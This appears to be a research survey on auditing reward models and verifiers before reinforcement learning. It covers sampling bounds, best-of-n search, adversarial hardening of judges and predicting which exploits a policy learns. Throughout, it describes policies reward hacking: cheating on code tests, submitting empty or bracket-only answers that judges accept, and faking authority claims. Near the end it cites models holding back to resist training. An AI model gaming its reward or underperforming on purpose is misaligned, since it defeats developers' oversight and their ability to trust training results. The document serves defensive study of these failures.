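The bound assumes that the auditor recognises every exploit in the sample. If the gold standard detects only 20% of them, the bound is five times as high, or about 1 in 270 for 4,000 answers.

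It also assumes that the answers are independent. Lyu and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 250 problems. If an exploit depends on the problem, that is less informative than one answer to each of 4,000 problems. Suppose the policy always uses an exploit on one problem in 100,000 and never on any other. The exploit's overall frequency is still 1 in 100,000, but a sample of 250 problems has only a 0.25% chance of including such a problem.

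A deliberate search can find much rarer exploits than random sampling can. Bukharin and colleagues' trained attacker found exploits on every test prompt, while an ordinary policy rarely did. But the $3/N$ bound doesn't apply to a deliberate search, because its answers are not a random sample of what the policy would write. A deliberate search that fails therefore gives no bound, so it makes sense for a developer to also take a random sample, which gives a definite but weak one.

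### From meeting an exploit to learning it

A policy can occasionally use an exploit without going on to learn it. Before Lyu and colleagues taught their policy any exploits, only 19 of its 174,760 answers, or about 1 in 9,200, used one of the 14 they were tracking. An audit of 4,000 answers would have had about a 65% chance of finding none. Missing them would have done no harm, because that policy didn't learn any of the exploits when it was trained.

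In runs where the researchers had made exploits more common, the exploits took hold after the judge had rewarded several hundred of them. Suppose 300 are enough. If training did not make an exploit more frequent, it would have to make up about 0.4% of the starting policy's answers to appear 300 times in 76,800 answers. An audit of 4,000 answers would then contain about 16 examples. A small audit can therefore be good evidence about a small training run, since it would easily find any exploit common enough to take hold.

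The same audit is much weaker evidence about a large run. With Xiaomi's batch size, 300 steps would produce about 7.5 million answers. An exploit would then need a starting frequency of only 4 in 100,000 to appear 300 times, and an audit of 4,000 answers would have a 15% chance of including it.

This calculation could be wrong in either direction. More than 300 appearances might be needed, because an update on a larger batch averages over many more answers and may dilute the effect of each exploit. But the calculation also leaves out the main difference between training and sampling, which is that training makes rewarded answers more likely as it proceeds. An exploit that starts below 4 in 100,000 could therefore still reach 300 appearances.

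### How large current training runs are

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger version of its model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. *MiMo-V2.6* puts each step at 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, because a single attempt at a task takes roughly 110,000 to 150,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 attempts, an auditor would need about 300,000 attempts, or 32 to 44 billion tokens. Sampling that many attempts is cheap when the policy writes short answers but expensive when it works as an agent.

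The available figures for the leading American companies are less direct. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. That money would pay for tasks and the software around them, so we can't infer from the sum how many answers a policy writes in one run. It does suggest that policies train on a very wide range of tasks, each of which may have its own exploits.

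Reinforcement learning may also take a growing share of training compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated from experiments that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. Today's leading models are vastly larger, so extending the trend to them would be risky.

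Developers can probably afford much larger audits than 4,000 answers. According to Epoch AI, final training runs account for only a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. If this is typical, an audit as large as the final reinforcement learning run would add modestly to a company's total compute costs. Checking the answers could be harder to afford, especially if the gold standard is a group of human experts.

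### Best-of-n search

Auditors can use best-of-n search to reduce the number of answers they have to check. They sample $n$ answers to a prompt from the starting policy and check only the one the reward model scores highest. Researchers also use it as a simple substitute for training, because it raises the reward without changing the policy's parameters.

To see how far best-of-n moves from the starting policy, rank all possible answers by their score on a scale $u$ from 0 to 1, so that an ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of $n$ answers then has probability density $n u^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

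$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$ answers. The KL divergence, measured in nats because the logarithms are natural, is about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$.

This formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. For example, if a model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every answer is so rare that the same one is unlikely to appear twice among the $n$ samples. Short exploits can be too common to meet this condition. If the answer the reward model scores highest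 is a lone bracket that the policy writes once in a thousand tries, the divergence never exceeds $\log 1000$, or about 6.9 nats, however large $n$ becomes.

Best-of-n finds rare exploits no more often than any other sample of the same size. If an exploit appears in 1 of every 100,000 answers to a prompt, a sample of $n = 1{,}000$ has only a 1% chance of including it. Best-of-n will therefore select it only 1% of the time, even if the reward model always scores it highest.

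Training can have a very different effect at the same KL divergence. Suppose it raises the frequency of this exploit and leaves everything else about the policy in proportion. The divergence between the old and new policies is then

$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the exploit's old frequency and $q$ its new one. With $p$ at 1 in 100,000, a divergence of 5.9 nats allows $q$ to reach about 57%. Best-of-1,000 and this trained policy are equally far from the starting policy by this measure, but one produces the exploit in 1% of its answers and the other in more than half. A clean best-of-n search is therefore no guarantee that a policy can safely train up to the same divergence.

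### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues studied both methods in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family. They wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score, measured relative to the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both formulas, the first term describes the early gain and the second describes the growing damage from exploiting the reward model's errors. The best-of-n score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at $d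 = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

The results give some evidence that a small search can predict a larger one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. But it predicted average quality under the same search method. An exploit in one answer out of 100,000 has almost no effect on the average, so the curve can look normal while the exploit is still rare.

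Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, and it reached a larger divergence before quality began to fall. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting any score, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same reward model score. Gao and colleagues also caution that their formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

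*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The researchers used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, so the result depends on GPT-4 being a good judge.

The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived from the amount of preference data can also be expressed in nats. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the possible gain from $M$ comparisons stops growing once the KL divergence reaches $\log(1 + 2M)$, and earlier if only some of the comparisons are relevant to a given prompt. That is about 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. Their experiments used best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers, or about 8 nats, and a related way of reweighting sampled answers. They trained no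 policies, so they did not test what happens when a policy moves beyond the answers it could easily have sampled at the start.

### What changes with language models as judges

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges. At each step the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, a judge chose the better one, and training made that story more likely relative to the other. The gold standard was a larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes.

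Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard more often on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight comparisons, the policy trained against the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold standard. Even among versions of a single reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy was better to train against than a later one with 82.3%.

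Under the reasoning judges, larger policies also reached their peak gold rating sooner. An eight-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, after about 50,000 stories, and a four-billion-parameter one around step 320. Two smaller policies were still near their best when the run ended, around step 460. A developer who tested the judge with one of these small policies could therefore have seen quality improve for more than three times as many steps as the largest policy took to peak.

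Gao and colleagues had found that policies with 1.2 billion and six billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The two results don't strictly conflict, because a larger policy might reach the same divergence in fewer steps. But a developer usually has to plan a run in steps, and the number of steps a small policy took to peak was a poor guide to the number a large one would take.

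The study's main weakness is its gold standard, which belongs to the same model family as the judges. When the researchers had another model compare the two kinds of policy, it chose the verdict-only kind in 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive. In one run with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated version began with the same line. This repetition evidently did not lower their gold-standard scores much, although many readers would count it heavily against them.

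The kind of exploit can change too. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) distinguishes fixed surface tricks, such as the bare openers that Zhao and colleagues studied, from errors that emerge when a model optimises its answers against a judge. These errors concern the meaning of the answer and also fool judges from other model families.

### Why a low average error is not enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines mathematically whether a reward model with very low average error is safe to train against, even without a large audit. The paper measures harm by regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. It calls a data distribution safe if low average error on it guarantees low regret, for every reward model with that error and every policy that is optimal for that reward model.

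Their first theorem is encouraging. If the data give every possible answer some probability, there is always an average error small enough to guarantee low regret. The required error, however, is proportional to the probability of the rarest answer. When each prompt calls for a single answer, the guarantee requires

$$\epsilon < \frac{L}{\sqrt{2}}\,\min_{x,y} D(x,y)$$

at best, where $\epsilon$ is the average error as a fraction of the reward's range, $L$ is the regret the developer will tolerate, and $D(x,y)$ is the probability of a prompt and answer in the data. If the rarest pair has a probability of one in a million and $L$ is 0.1, the average error must be below about 7 in 100 million. Most individual answers from a language model are far rarer than one in a million, so no developer could meet this condition in practice.

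A reward model can meet any fixed error target and still lead to a harmful policy. Suppose a developer accepts an average error of 1%, and harmful answers in some unusual style make up 0.5% of the data. Fluri and colleagues give the example of harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. The reward model could give all of these answers the highest possible score and still meet the target, and a policy that maximises the score could then write only such answers. If there are at least 100 such styles with no answers in common, at least one must make up 1% of the data or less, so this failure is possible whatever the data distribution.

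A penalty for moving away from the starting policy does not generally solve the problem. The researchers prove this for reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty, provided every prompt has a bad answer that the starting policy gives rarely enough. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1, switching entirely to an answer that the starting policy gives once in a million tries incurs a penalty of about 1.4 points of reward. If the reward model overrates that answer by five points, so that it scores two points above the average answer, switching still raises the reward after the penalty. This mistake adds only five millionths of a point to the average error on the starting policy's answers. As an answer becomes rarer, the penalty for switching to it grows only logarithmically, while its contribution to the average error shrinks in proportion to its frequency.

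These worst-case results prove that a reward model with low average error can lead to a bad policy, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce such a reward model. They also assume that the policy is optimal for the reward it receives, whereas real training often stops well before that. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that worst cases differ from practice and that particular training methods may avoid the worst errors. They leave open how many failures in real systems arise this way.

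The theorems also give little reason to doubt red-teaming itself. They concern average error on a fixed distribution, while a red team deliberately looks for answers that are rare in the data, so its findings can add information that the average leaves out. The theorems do show that a low error rate on sampled answers is not a general guarantee for a policy that will optimise against the reward model.

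### Forecasting rare exploits

An auditor might be able to estimate the risk from exploits too rare to appear in a small sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for the similar problem of predicting whether a model that behaves well in a small test will misbehave when it receives many more requests.

Their method first measures, for each test query, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be informative even if the behaviour never occurs. The researchers found that if $p$ is the probability for the most dangerous query in a set, $-\log p$ tends to shrink by about the same factor each time the set becomes ten times larger. They estimate this factor from the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extend the trend to larger sets.

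For example, suppose the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour once in a million tries, and the worst in 1,000 produces it once in 10,000 tries. Then $-\log p$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

In tests on requests for dangerous information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that accurate, and 34% were too low. This is much better than assuming a clean test means no risk, but a tenfold error could easily matter to a developer deciding whether to go ahead.

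The method could help an auditor estimate how often the starting policy would produce a known exploit on the worst prompts in a large training set, but it is harder to use for unknown exploits. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a particular response chosen beforehand. When they instead counted how often sampled responses contained a keyword, they needed 100 to 500 responses per query. An auditor who doesn't know what the exploit looks like can't calculate its probability directly, and can count it only after it has appeared and the gold standard has detected it.

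The bigger obstacle is that the forecasts assume a fixed model and a fixed distribution of queries. The researchers leave changes in the distribution to future work and note that real adversaries may adapt their queries. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes after every step, towards whatever the reward model overrates. A forecast could correctly predict that an exploit appears in 1 of every 100,000 answers at the start, but by the formula for a change in frequency, a policy that has moved by only one nat could produce it in about 12% of its answers.

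More data from the starting policy would make the original forecast more precise, but it wouldn't account for how training changes the policy. The auditor would need new samples from the changed policy for that. Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts while a model is in use, and a developer could do the same at checkpoints during training. Each forecast would then have to cover only the steps until the next checkpoint, though it could still fail if an exploit spread quickly before then.

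## What trained policies did after the reward model had been audited

When a search finds no exploits in a reward model, researchers can check that result by training a policy against the same model and seeing whether it finds one the search missed. Few have done both, and most of the policies they trained were small, but the results include correct predictions, false alarms and clear misses.

### Training against hardened reward models

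After each round of attack, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the exploits it found to their preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Each attacker used 192 GPU-hours, as much as an ordinary policy training run. The whole procedure, including two rounds of attack and the final policy training, took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. By the time the attack stopped succeeding, the search for exploits had therefore used at least twice as much compute as training the policy would.

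They then trained policies against the hardened reward models. In the synthetic setting, they report a higher gold score and "minimal reward hacking". The policy's best score was only slightly above that of ordinary training, so the main gain was that quality held up better as training went on. In the realistic setting, with other models as judges, ordinary training gave its best results after about 80 steps. Policies trained against the hardened reward models improved for two to three times as long, or roughly 160 to 240 steps.

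Another method, which adds random answers from other prompts to the reward model's training data, also made policy training more stable, but less so than deliberately found exploits did. This suggests that finding exploits deliberately made a difference.

At equal compute, a purpose-built attacker therefore seems to have found, or led the team to repair, most of what a policy would exploit in a run of ordinary length. This is weaker evidence of coverage than it may appear, because some reward hacking remained, and an improvement that lasts three times as long can still end. Using more than about 1,000 exploits also made the final policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the exploits were too similar. If so, the attack may have stopped succeeding because it had run out of variations on a few weaknesses.

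The same method did less well when Beigi and colleagues used it as a baseline on programming tasks where a policy could cheat on the tests. With it, the policy cheated 36.4% of the time, compared with 56.9% after ordinary training and 3.8% before any training. The study compared finished defences and didn't check whether the attack had stopped succeeding, so this result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one.

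A reward model can also improve training even if adversarial searches still defeat it easily. Tamber and colleagues hardened reward models against several kinds of small edits and inserted sentences at once. Word swaps proposed by a language model still succeeded in 97% of attacks, down from 99%, but needed an average of 83 steps instead of 49. Policies trained against the hardened models moved less far from their starting point. A judge from Google preferred their answers 46% of the time and those of ordinarily trained policies 40–43% of the time; the rest were ties. The improvement is small, and the team measured the attacks on a smaller reward model than the one used to train the policies in these comparisons.

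### A repair that reached further than the search

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for short, natural-looking strings that make a judge accept a wrong answer. Their search followed the judge's predictions of likely text, because a policy might write such strings too. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter judge to reject these strings, then trained a half-billion-parameter policy ten times against each version of the judge.

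Each run produced 8,000 answers, and the researchers counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones. On competition mathematics problems, five of the ten runs against the original judge collapsed, and none of the ten against the hardened judge did. On easier word problems, three runs against the original judge collapsed and none against the hardened judge did. The hardened judge still accepted an average of 42 wrong answers in each competition-mathematics run, and in two of those ten runs the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 words.

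About 88% of the wrong answers that the original judge accepted were empty. The policies had found this exploit by themselves, and it was not among the strings that the search had supplied. The hardened judge accepted only 74 empty answers across all 20 runs, compared with 11,594 for the original, so the repair worked on an exploit that the search had missed. A developer can't count on this, but a repaired reward model may be safer than the list of known exploits suggests.

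Li and colleagues also attacked the hardened judge again. A new search based on the judge's own predictions succeeded in none of 807 cases. But when they repeated the original search on two other models, the new strings it produced still fooled the hardened judge on about 10% of questions. A developer who had run only the search based on the judge's predictions would have reported finding no exploits.

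### Whether ordinary training is a milder threat

Beigi and colleagues make an argument very close to the conservative-adversary standard. Their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, sets an attacker, the Hacker, against a detector, the Auditor, which uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

$$R_\theta(x,y) + \lambda \log A(x,y),$$

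so it does best with answers that score highly and also look genuine to the Auditor. To collect examples of exploits for the Auditor, the researchers select Hacker answers that score far above the answer people preferred. They also require that the reward model represents these answers in an unusual way, judging by how it represents the preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt.

After this contest, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on a discounted reward:

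$$R_\theta(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 2$, an answer the Auditor rates 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, while one rated 20% likely keeps 4%. Beigi and colleagues say the frozen Auditor can withstand ordinary training because the Hacker explicitly tried to evade it, and an ordinary policy applies milder pressure.

One of their ablations (experiments that change a single part of the method) supports this. When they trained the Hacker on the policy's discounted reward instead of its own, the share of verified exploits among its answers fell from 71% to 44%. The policy's objective also rewards good answers that score highly, so training on it is a less focused search for exploits.

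In other respects, the policy isn't clearly under less pressure than the Hacker was. Its reward also rises when it fools the Auditor, and its penalty for moving away from the starting policy is half as large as the Hacker's. The policy also has an entire training run to adapt to a fixed Auditor, while the Hacker faced one that kept learning.

The results for an eight-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B, show how well the frozen Auditor held up:

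| | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Giving up correct answers when the user disagrees | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |

The Auditor prevented more than 90% of the increase in the second and third rows, but only about three quarters of the increase in cheating on tests. After training, the policy cheated almost five times as often as before. If the argument about milder pressure were fully correct, very little of the increase in cheating should have remained.

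More of the reward hacking survived in the coding task than in the task about user disagreement, even though the Auditor misclassified a smaller share of the coding answers (5–6%, compared with 7–9%) when tested on fixed sets of highly scored answers. The policy may have moved towards the kinds of cheating that the Auditor was worst at recognising, or the small reward still given for detected exploits may have been enough to reinforce some of them.

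The ablations support the view that a stronger adversary produces a better defence. When the Hacker had little incentive to evade the Auditor ($\lambda = 0.1$), the final policy cheated on 29.6% of coding tasks. The rate fell to 18.4% at the standard setting of 0.5. Doubling the incentive from there reduced cheating only to 17.5%, and the policy solved fewer problems. Strengthening the Hacker in this way seems unlikely to remove the remaining cheating.

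How much the Auditor reduced cheating also depended on which exploits the Hacker had practised. In one set of runs, an Auditor trained on the task about user disagreement reduced cheating on code from 61.3% to only 48.2%, while one trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. An adversary that is stronger than the policy at one kind of exploit may therefore not represent the policy well at another.

Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's exploits without using an Auditor, and the policy then cheated 32.3% of the time. They suggest that a policy can eventually find a way around a one-time repair, while the Auditor keeps checking throughout training. But the frozen Auditor is also a one-time repair. Its advantage over retraining more likely comes from using information that the reward model's final score discards. Among highly scored answers, the reward model gave genuine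 answers and exploits almost the same average score (0.91 and 0.89), while the Auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 and 0.21.

### False alarms and false reassurance

Audits of verifiers have both understated and overstated how much policies exploit them during training. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the policy exploited a fine-tuned verifier that was more accurate than its base model. The policy did not exploit the base model, although that model also accepted many trick answers in later tests.

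The later probes covered 13 kinds of trick on each of 471 problems, for 6,123 answers in total. The results gave little indication of which verifier would fail. The fine-tuned verifier accepted nearly empty answers somewhat more often than its base model (29.5% against 23.6%), but it accepted gibberish only about half as often (10.6% against 20.8%).

The training runs were far larger than the probes. Each batch contained 8,192 answers, so the policy had generated about 3.7 million by the time the reward diverged from true quality, at around iteration 450. The same verifier failed on a second mathematics dataset after about 400 steps, and on science questions after about 200. In the science run, the policy's best result on a graduate-level test was 35.9%, slightly below the 36.4% it had scored before training.

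Li and colleagues found a similar pair of surprises with two other verifiers. The table shows their results beside those of Huang and colleagues. The two groups used different probes, so the percentages can only be compared within each group's results.

| Verifier | Result of the probes | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned verifier (Huang and colleagues) | Accepted 30% of nearly empty answers | Reward hacking |
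| Its base model (Huang and colleagues) | Accepted 24% of nearly empty answers | No reward hacking seen |
| xVerify-3B (Huang and colleagues) | Accepted 0.2% of nearly empty answers | No reward hacking seen |
| Omni-Judge (Li and colleagues) | Fooled on 49–100% of questions, depending on the dataset | No collapse |
| General-Verifier (Li and colleagues) | Fooled on 0–4% of questions | Collapse in all five runs |

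The audit's prediction was correct for xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. During training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the gold standard.

Omni-Judge's weakness was a false alarm for this policy, which had only half a billion parameters and never wrote the strings that fooled the judge. Another policy might write them, just as a stronger one might have exploited Huang and colleagues' base model. But a larger policy does not always exploit a judge more. When Li and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter policy against their unhardened judge, the judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers in three runs, compared with a median of 168 for the smaller policy.

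General-Verifier is the more worrying case, because it had looked safe in the probes. The policy sometimes produced solutions that stopped before reaching an answer. While reasoning about such a solution, the verifier would make up an answer and then approve it. About half of the 8,000 answers in each run were wrong but accepted. The probes had used short strings in place of a solution, so they did not test for this.

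General-Verifier didn't fail in all of Huang and colleagues' runs. In one, it judged only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and the seven-billion-parameter policy averaged 60.6 across mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.7 for a policy trained with the rules alone. Whether a verifier is safe to train against therefore depends partly on the policy and the rest of the training set-up.

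### Predicting which exploit comes first

Lyu and colleagues tested whether an audit of both the judge and the policy could make better predictions. A policy can learn an exploit only if it writes the exploit and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates to obtain what they call exposure. For exploit $f$, the expected number of rewarded examples in each training step is

$$256 \times \hat{p}_f \times \mathrm{FPR}_f,$$

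where 256 is the number of answers in a step, $\hat{p}_f$ is the exploit's propensity, or how often the starting policy produces it, and $\mathrm{FPR}_f$ is its false-positive rate, the share of cases in which the judge wrongly accepts it.

In one run, 2.1% of the starting policy's answers claimed authority for an answer without showing any work. The judge accepted 61% of these claims, and their exposure was 3.3. The judge accepted 90% of vague statements that the answer could be proven, but these appeared in only 0.6% of the policy's answers, so their exposure was 1.4. The policy exploited claims of authority first, as exposure predicted, whereas the false-positive rate alone would have predicted that it would start with the vague statements.

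The study covered 14 kinds of exploit, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy rarely produced any of them naturally, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing about a quarter of them with exploits. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies. This meant an exploit could be common in one run and rare in another while the judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same.

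The researchers recorded the exposures before training, then did 36 main runs with seven judges, three of which started from policies that had learned no exploits. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. An exploit counted as established once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

In all 12 runs where this happened, the exploit with the highest exposure became established first. That exploit had the highest false-positive rate in six of the runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs it had neither, so neither half of the audit would have been enough on its own to identify it.

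False-positive rates worked much better for the easier task of separating exploits that became established from those that did not. In runs with the four main judges, ranking exploits by false-positive rate put an established exploit above one that wasn't in 94% of comparisons. Ranking by exposure did so in 97%, and ranking by the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did so in only 38%, which is worse than guessing.

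Exposure also explains much of the difference between Huang and colleagues' two verifiers. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone opening bracket on 63% of problems, while its base model accepted one on 13%. Huang and colleagues' probe results hid this gap because they were averaged over many nearly empty answers. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs against it, but exploited the base model only in the one run where an exploit's exposure was high enough.

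The researchers could also estimate when the first exploit would become established. They divided 280 by the exposure to get the approximate step, so an exposure of 3.3 implied about step 80. In the run described above, the first exploit became established at step 60, earlier than estimated but within the predicted range of 44 to 153.

Because exploits had replaced so much of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, Lyu and colleagues did six more runs with only two kinds of exploit, which together made up 3–3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of the two simpler measures gave different predictions of which exploit would come first. Exposure predicted the first exploit correctly in all six runs, and that exploit became established within the predicted range each time.

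### Why hard problems matter

High exposure did not lead to established exploits on easy problems. The researchers compared 12 pairs of runs that used the same judge and starting policy but problems of different difficulty. On hard problems, which the base policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, an exploit became established in seven of the 12 runs, at exposures as low as 1.9. On easy problems, which the base policy had solved five to seven times in eight, no exploit became established, though exposure reached 9.4.

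Early in training, the judges accepted 61–67% of answers on easy problems and 19–23% on hard ones, so a trick that worked 60% of the time had an advantage only on the hard ones. A second score takes account of this:

$$\hat{p}_f\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}_f - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

Here $q_0$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. This score raised the share of correct comparisons from 97% to 99%, mainly by removing false alarms on easy problems. Auditors should therefore measure exposure on the problems the policy will train on, focusing most on those it usually gets wrong.

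### Masked exploits and later takeovers

A developer who finds an exploit will usually try to block it. To simulate this, Lyu and colleagues recorded new predictions, then repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one kind of exploit. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none.

In two of the runs, the blocked exploit was the one with the highest false-positive rate. The policy would have learned a different exploit first anyway, and it still did. In the other two, the blocked exploit was the one the policy had originally learned first. The policy learned another instead, and the first sign of reward hacking appeared only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. Repairing the most obvious flaw, or even the most dangerous one, may therefore delay reward hacking only briefly.

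The one wrong prediction fits the explanation for hard problems. The judge accepted the predicted exploit 30% of the time, but accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the exploit gave almost no advantage. The policy instead learned an exploit with a false-positive rate of 61%.

Exposure was much less useful for predicting what happened after the first exploit. In six runs a second exploit became established later, and in each case the judge accepted it more often than the first. In one of the runs with two kinds of exploit, the claims of authority became established at step 50. The vague statements became established at step 70 and had replaced the claims by the end. The vague statements' exposure before training was 0.9, less than half the lowest level that had led to a first exploit in the main runs.

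This happens because the standard for comparison changes. Once most answers in a group use a trick that the judge accepts 61% of the time, that trick is only average and gains nothing. A trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time then beats the average and spreads, provided the policy still produces it occasionally. In another run with the same judge, the vague statements had disappeared from the policy's answers, and the claims of authority stayed dominant.

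A low exposure is therefore reassuring only until the policy adopts another exploit. To predict later exploits, an auditor would need to measure propensities again on the changed policy. False-positive rates also become more informative at that stage, because training favors the exploit that the judge accepts most often, if the policy still produces it.

### How far these predictions extend

Lyu and colleagues provide strong evidence that exposure matters, because they recorded predictions in advance and changed propensity while keeping the judge the same. But the policy was small, each run lasted only 300 steps, and all the problems had whole-number answers. The 12 main runs with an established exploit started from only three policies. Deliberately teaching a policy exploits may also differ from the way they arise naturally.

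The study predicted which of 14 known kinds of exploit a policy would learn first. It did not test whether the list was complete, and the researchers note that larger policies may find others. Such a list can also go out of date. A 27-billion-parameter judge released in 2026 accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 1.5% of problems, so the researchers expected no exploitation and did not train against it. General-Verifier had also resisted nearly all the strings that Li and colleagues tried, but policies found another way to exploit it.

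A search aimed at General-Verifier would have given some warning about it. Li and colleagues had taken their strings from searches of other models. When they wrote ten attacks to suit General-Verifier's format, at least one fooled it on 32% of competition mathematics problems. These attacks still exposed a different flaw from the one the policy exploited.

Something similar happened with the process reward model that resisted Tiwari and colleagues' gradient search. In both cases, a small policy found an exploit that required no skill, which the search had missed because it never tried an unfinished solution. These misses are therefore not evidence that the policies were more capable than the red teams. The experiments provide much less evidence about exploits that require skill, because the largest policy tested had only eight billion parameters.

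## Strengthening the red team or restraining the policy

A developer can reduce the risk that the policy finds flaws in the reward model that an audit missed, either by making the red team's search more like the policy's or by limiting how much the policy searches before the next check.

### Rehearsal runs

The closest stand-in for a policy in training is a copy that is also being trained. In a rehearsal run, the developer trains this copy against the reward model only to see which exploits appear. The copy starts from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) and works on the same problems with the same tools. To make it at least as strong as the real policy, the developer can leave out the KL penalty and train for more steps than the real run will have. Without the penalty, rare answers with high scores become common more easily, and the extra steps allow time for slower exploits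 to develop.

A rehearsal removes the policy's advantages in capability, number of attempts and adaptation. The copy of the policy gains new abilities during training, as the real policy will. This makes rehearsals especially useful for exploits that take skill to write, where people and weaker models are poor substitutes for the policy.

Sampling answers from the starting policy won't reveal a reward hack that the policy only learns during training. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, deliberately looked for hacks that a model learns in training but shows at extremely low or undetectable levels beforehand. An audit of the starting model would probably have missed them.

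The developer still has to recognise the exploits in what the copy writes, and a rehearsal doesn't make that easier. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can resist training by holding back, so a capable policy might also hold back in a rehearsal.

### What a rehearsal costs

A full rehearsal costs at least as much as the run it protects. For the larger version of MiMo-V2.6, one rehearsal of equal length would have raised Xiaomi's spending on reinforcement learning from $2.6 million to $5.2 million. If the rehearsal found an exploit, the repaired reward model would need another rehearsal.

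This objection is weaker than it looks, because the developer may be able to use the policy from a clean rehearsal. If the copy trained with the real settings and no exploit appeared, the developer can keep the copy and cancel the real run. If the rehearsal left out the KL penalty or ran too long, one of its earlier checkpoints may be good enough to use. Rehearsals then add training mainly when they reveal a problem, which a real run would probably have hit too. However, the assurance now comes from inspecting a finished policy rather than from a prediction about the reward model.

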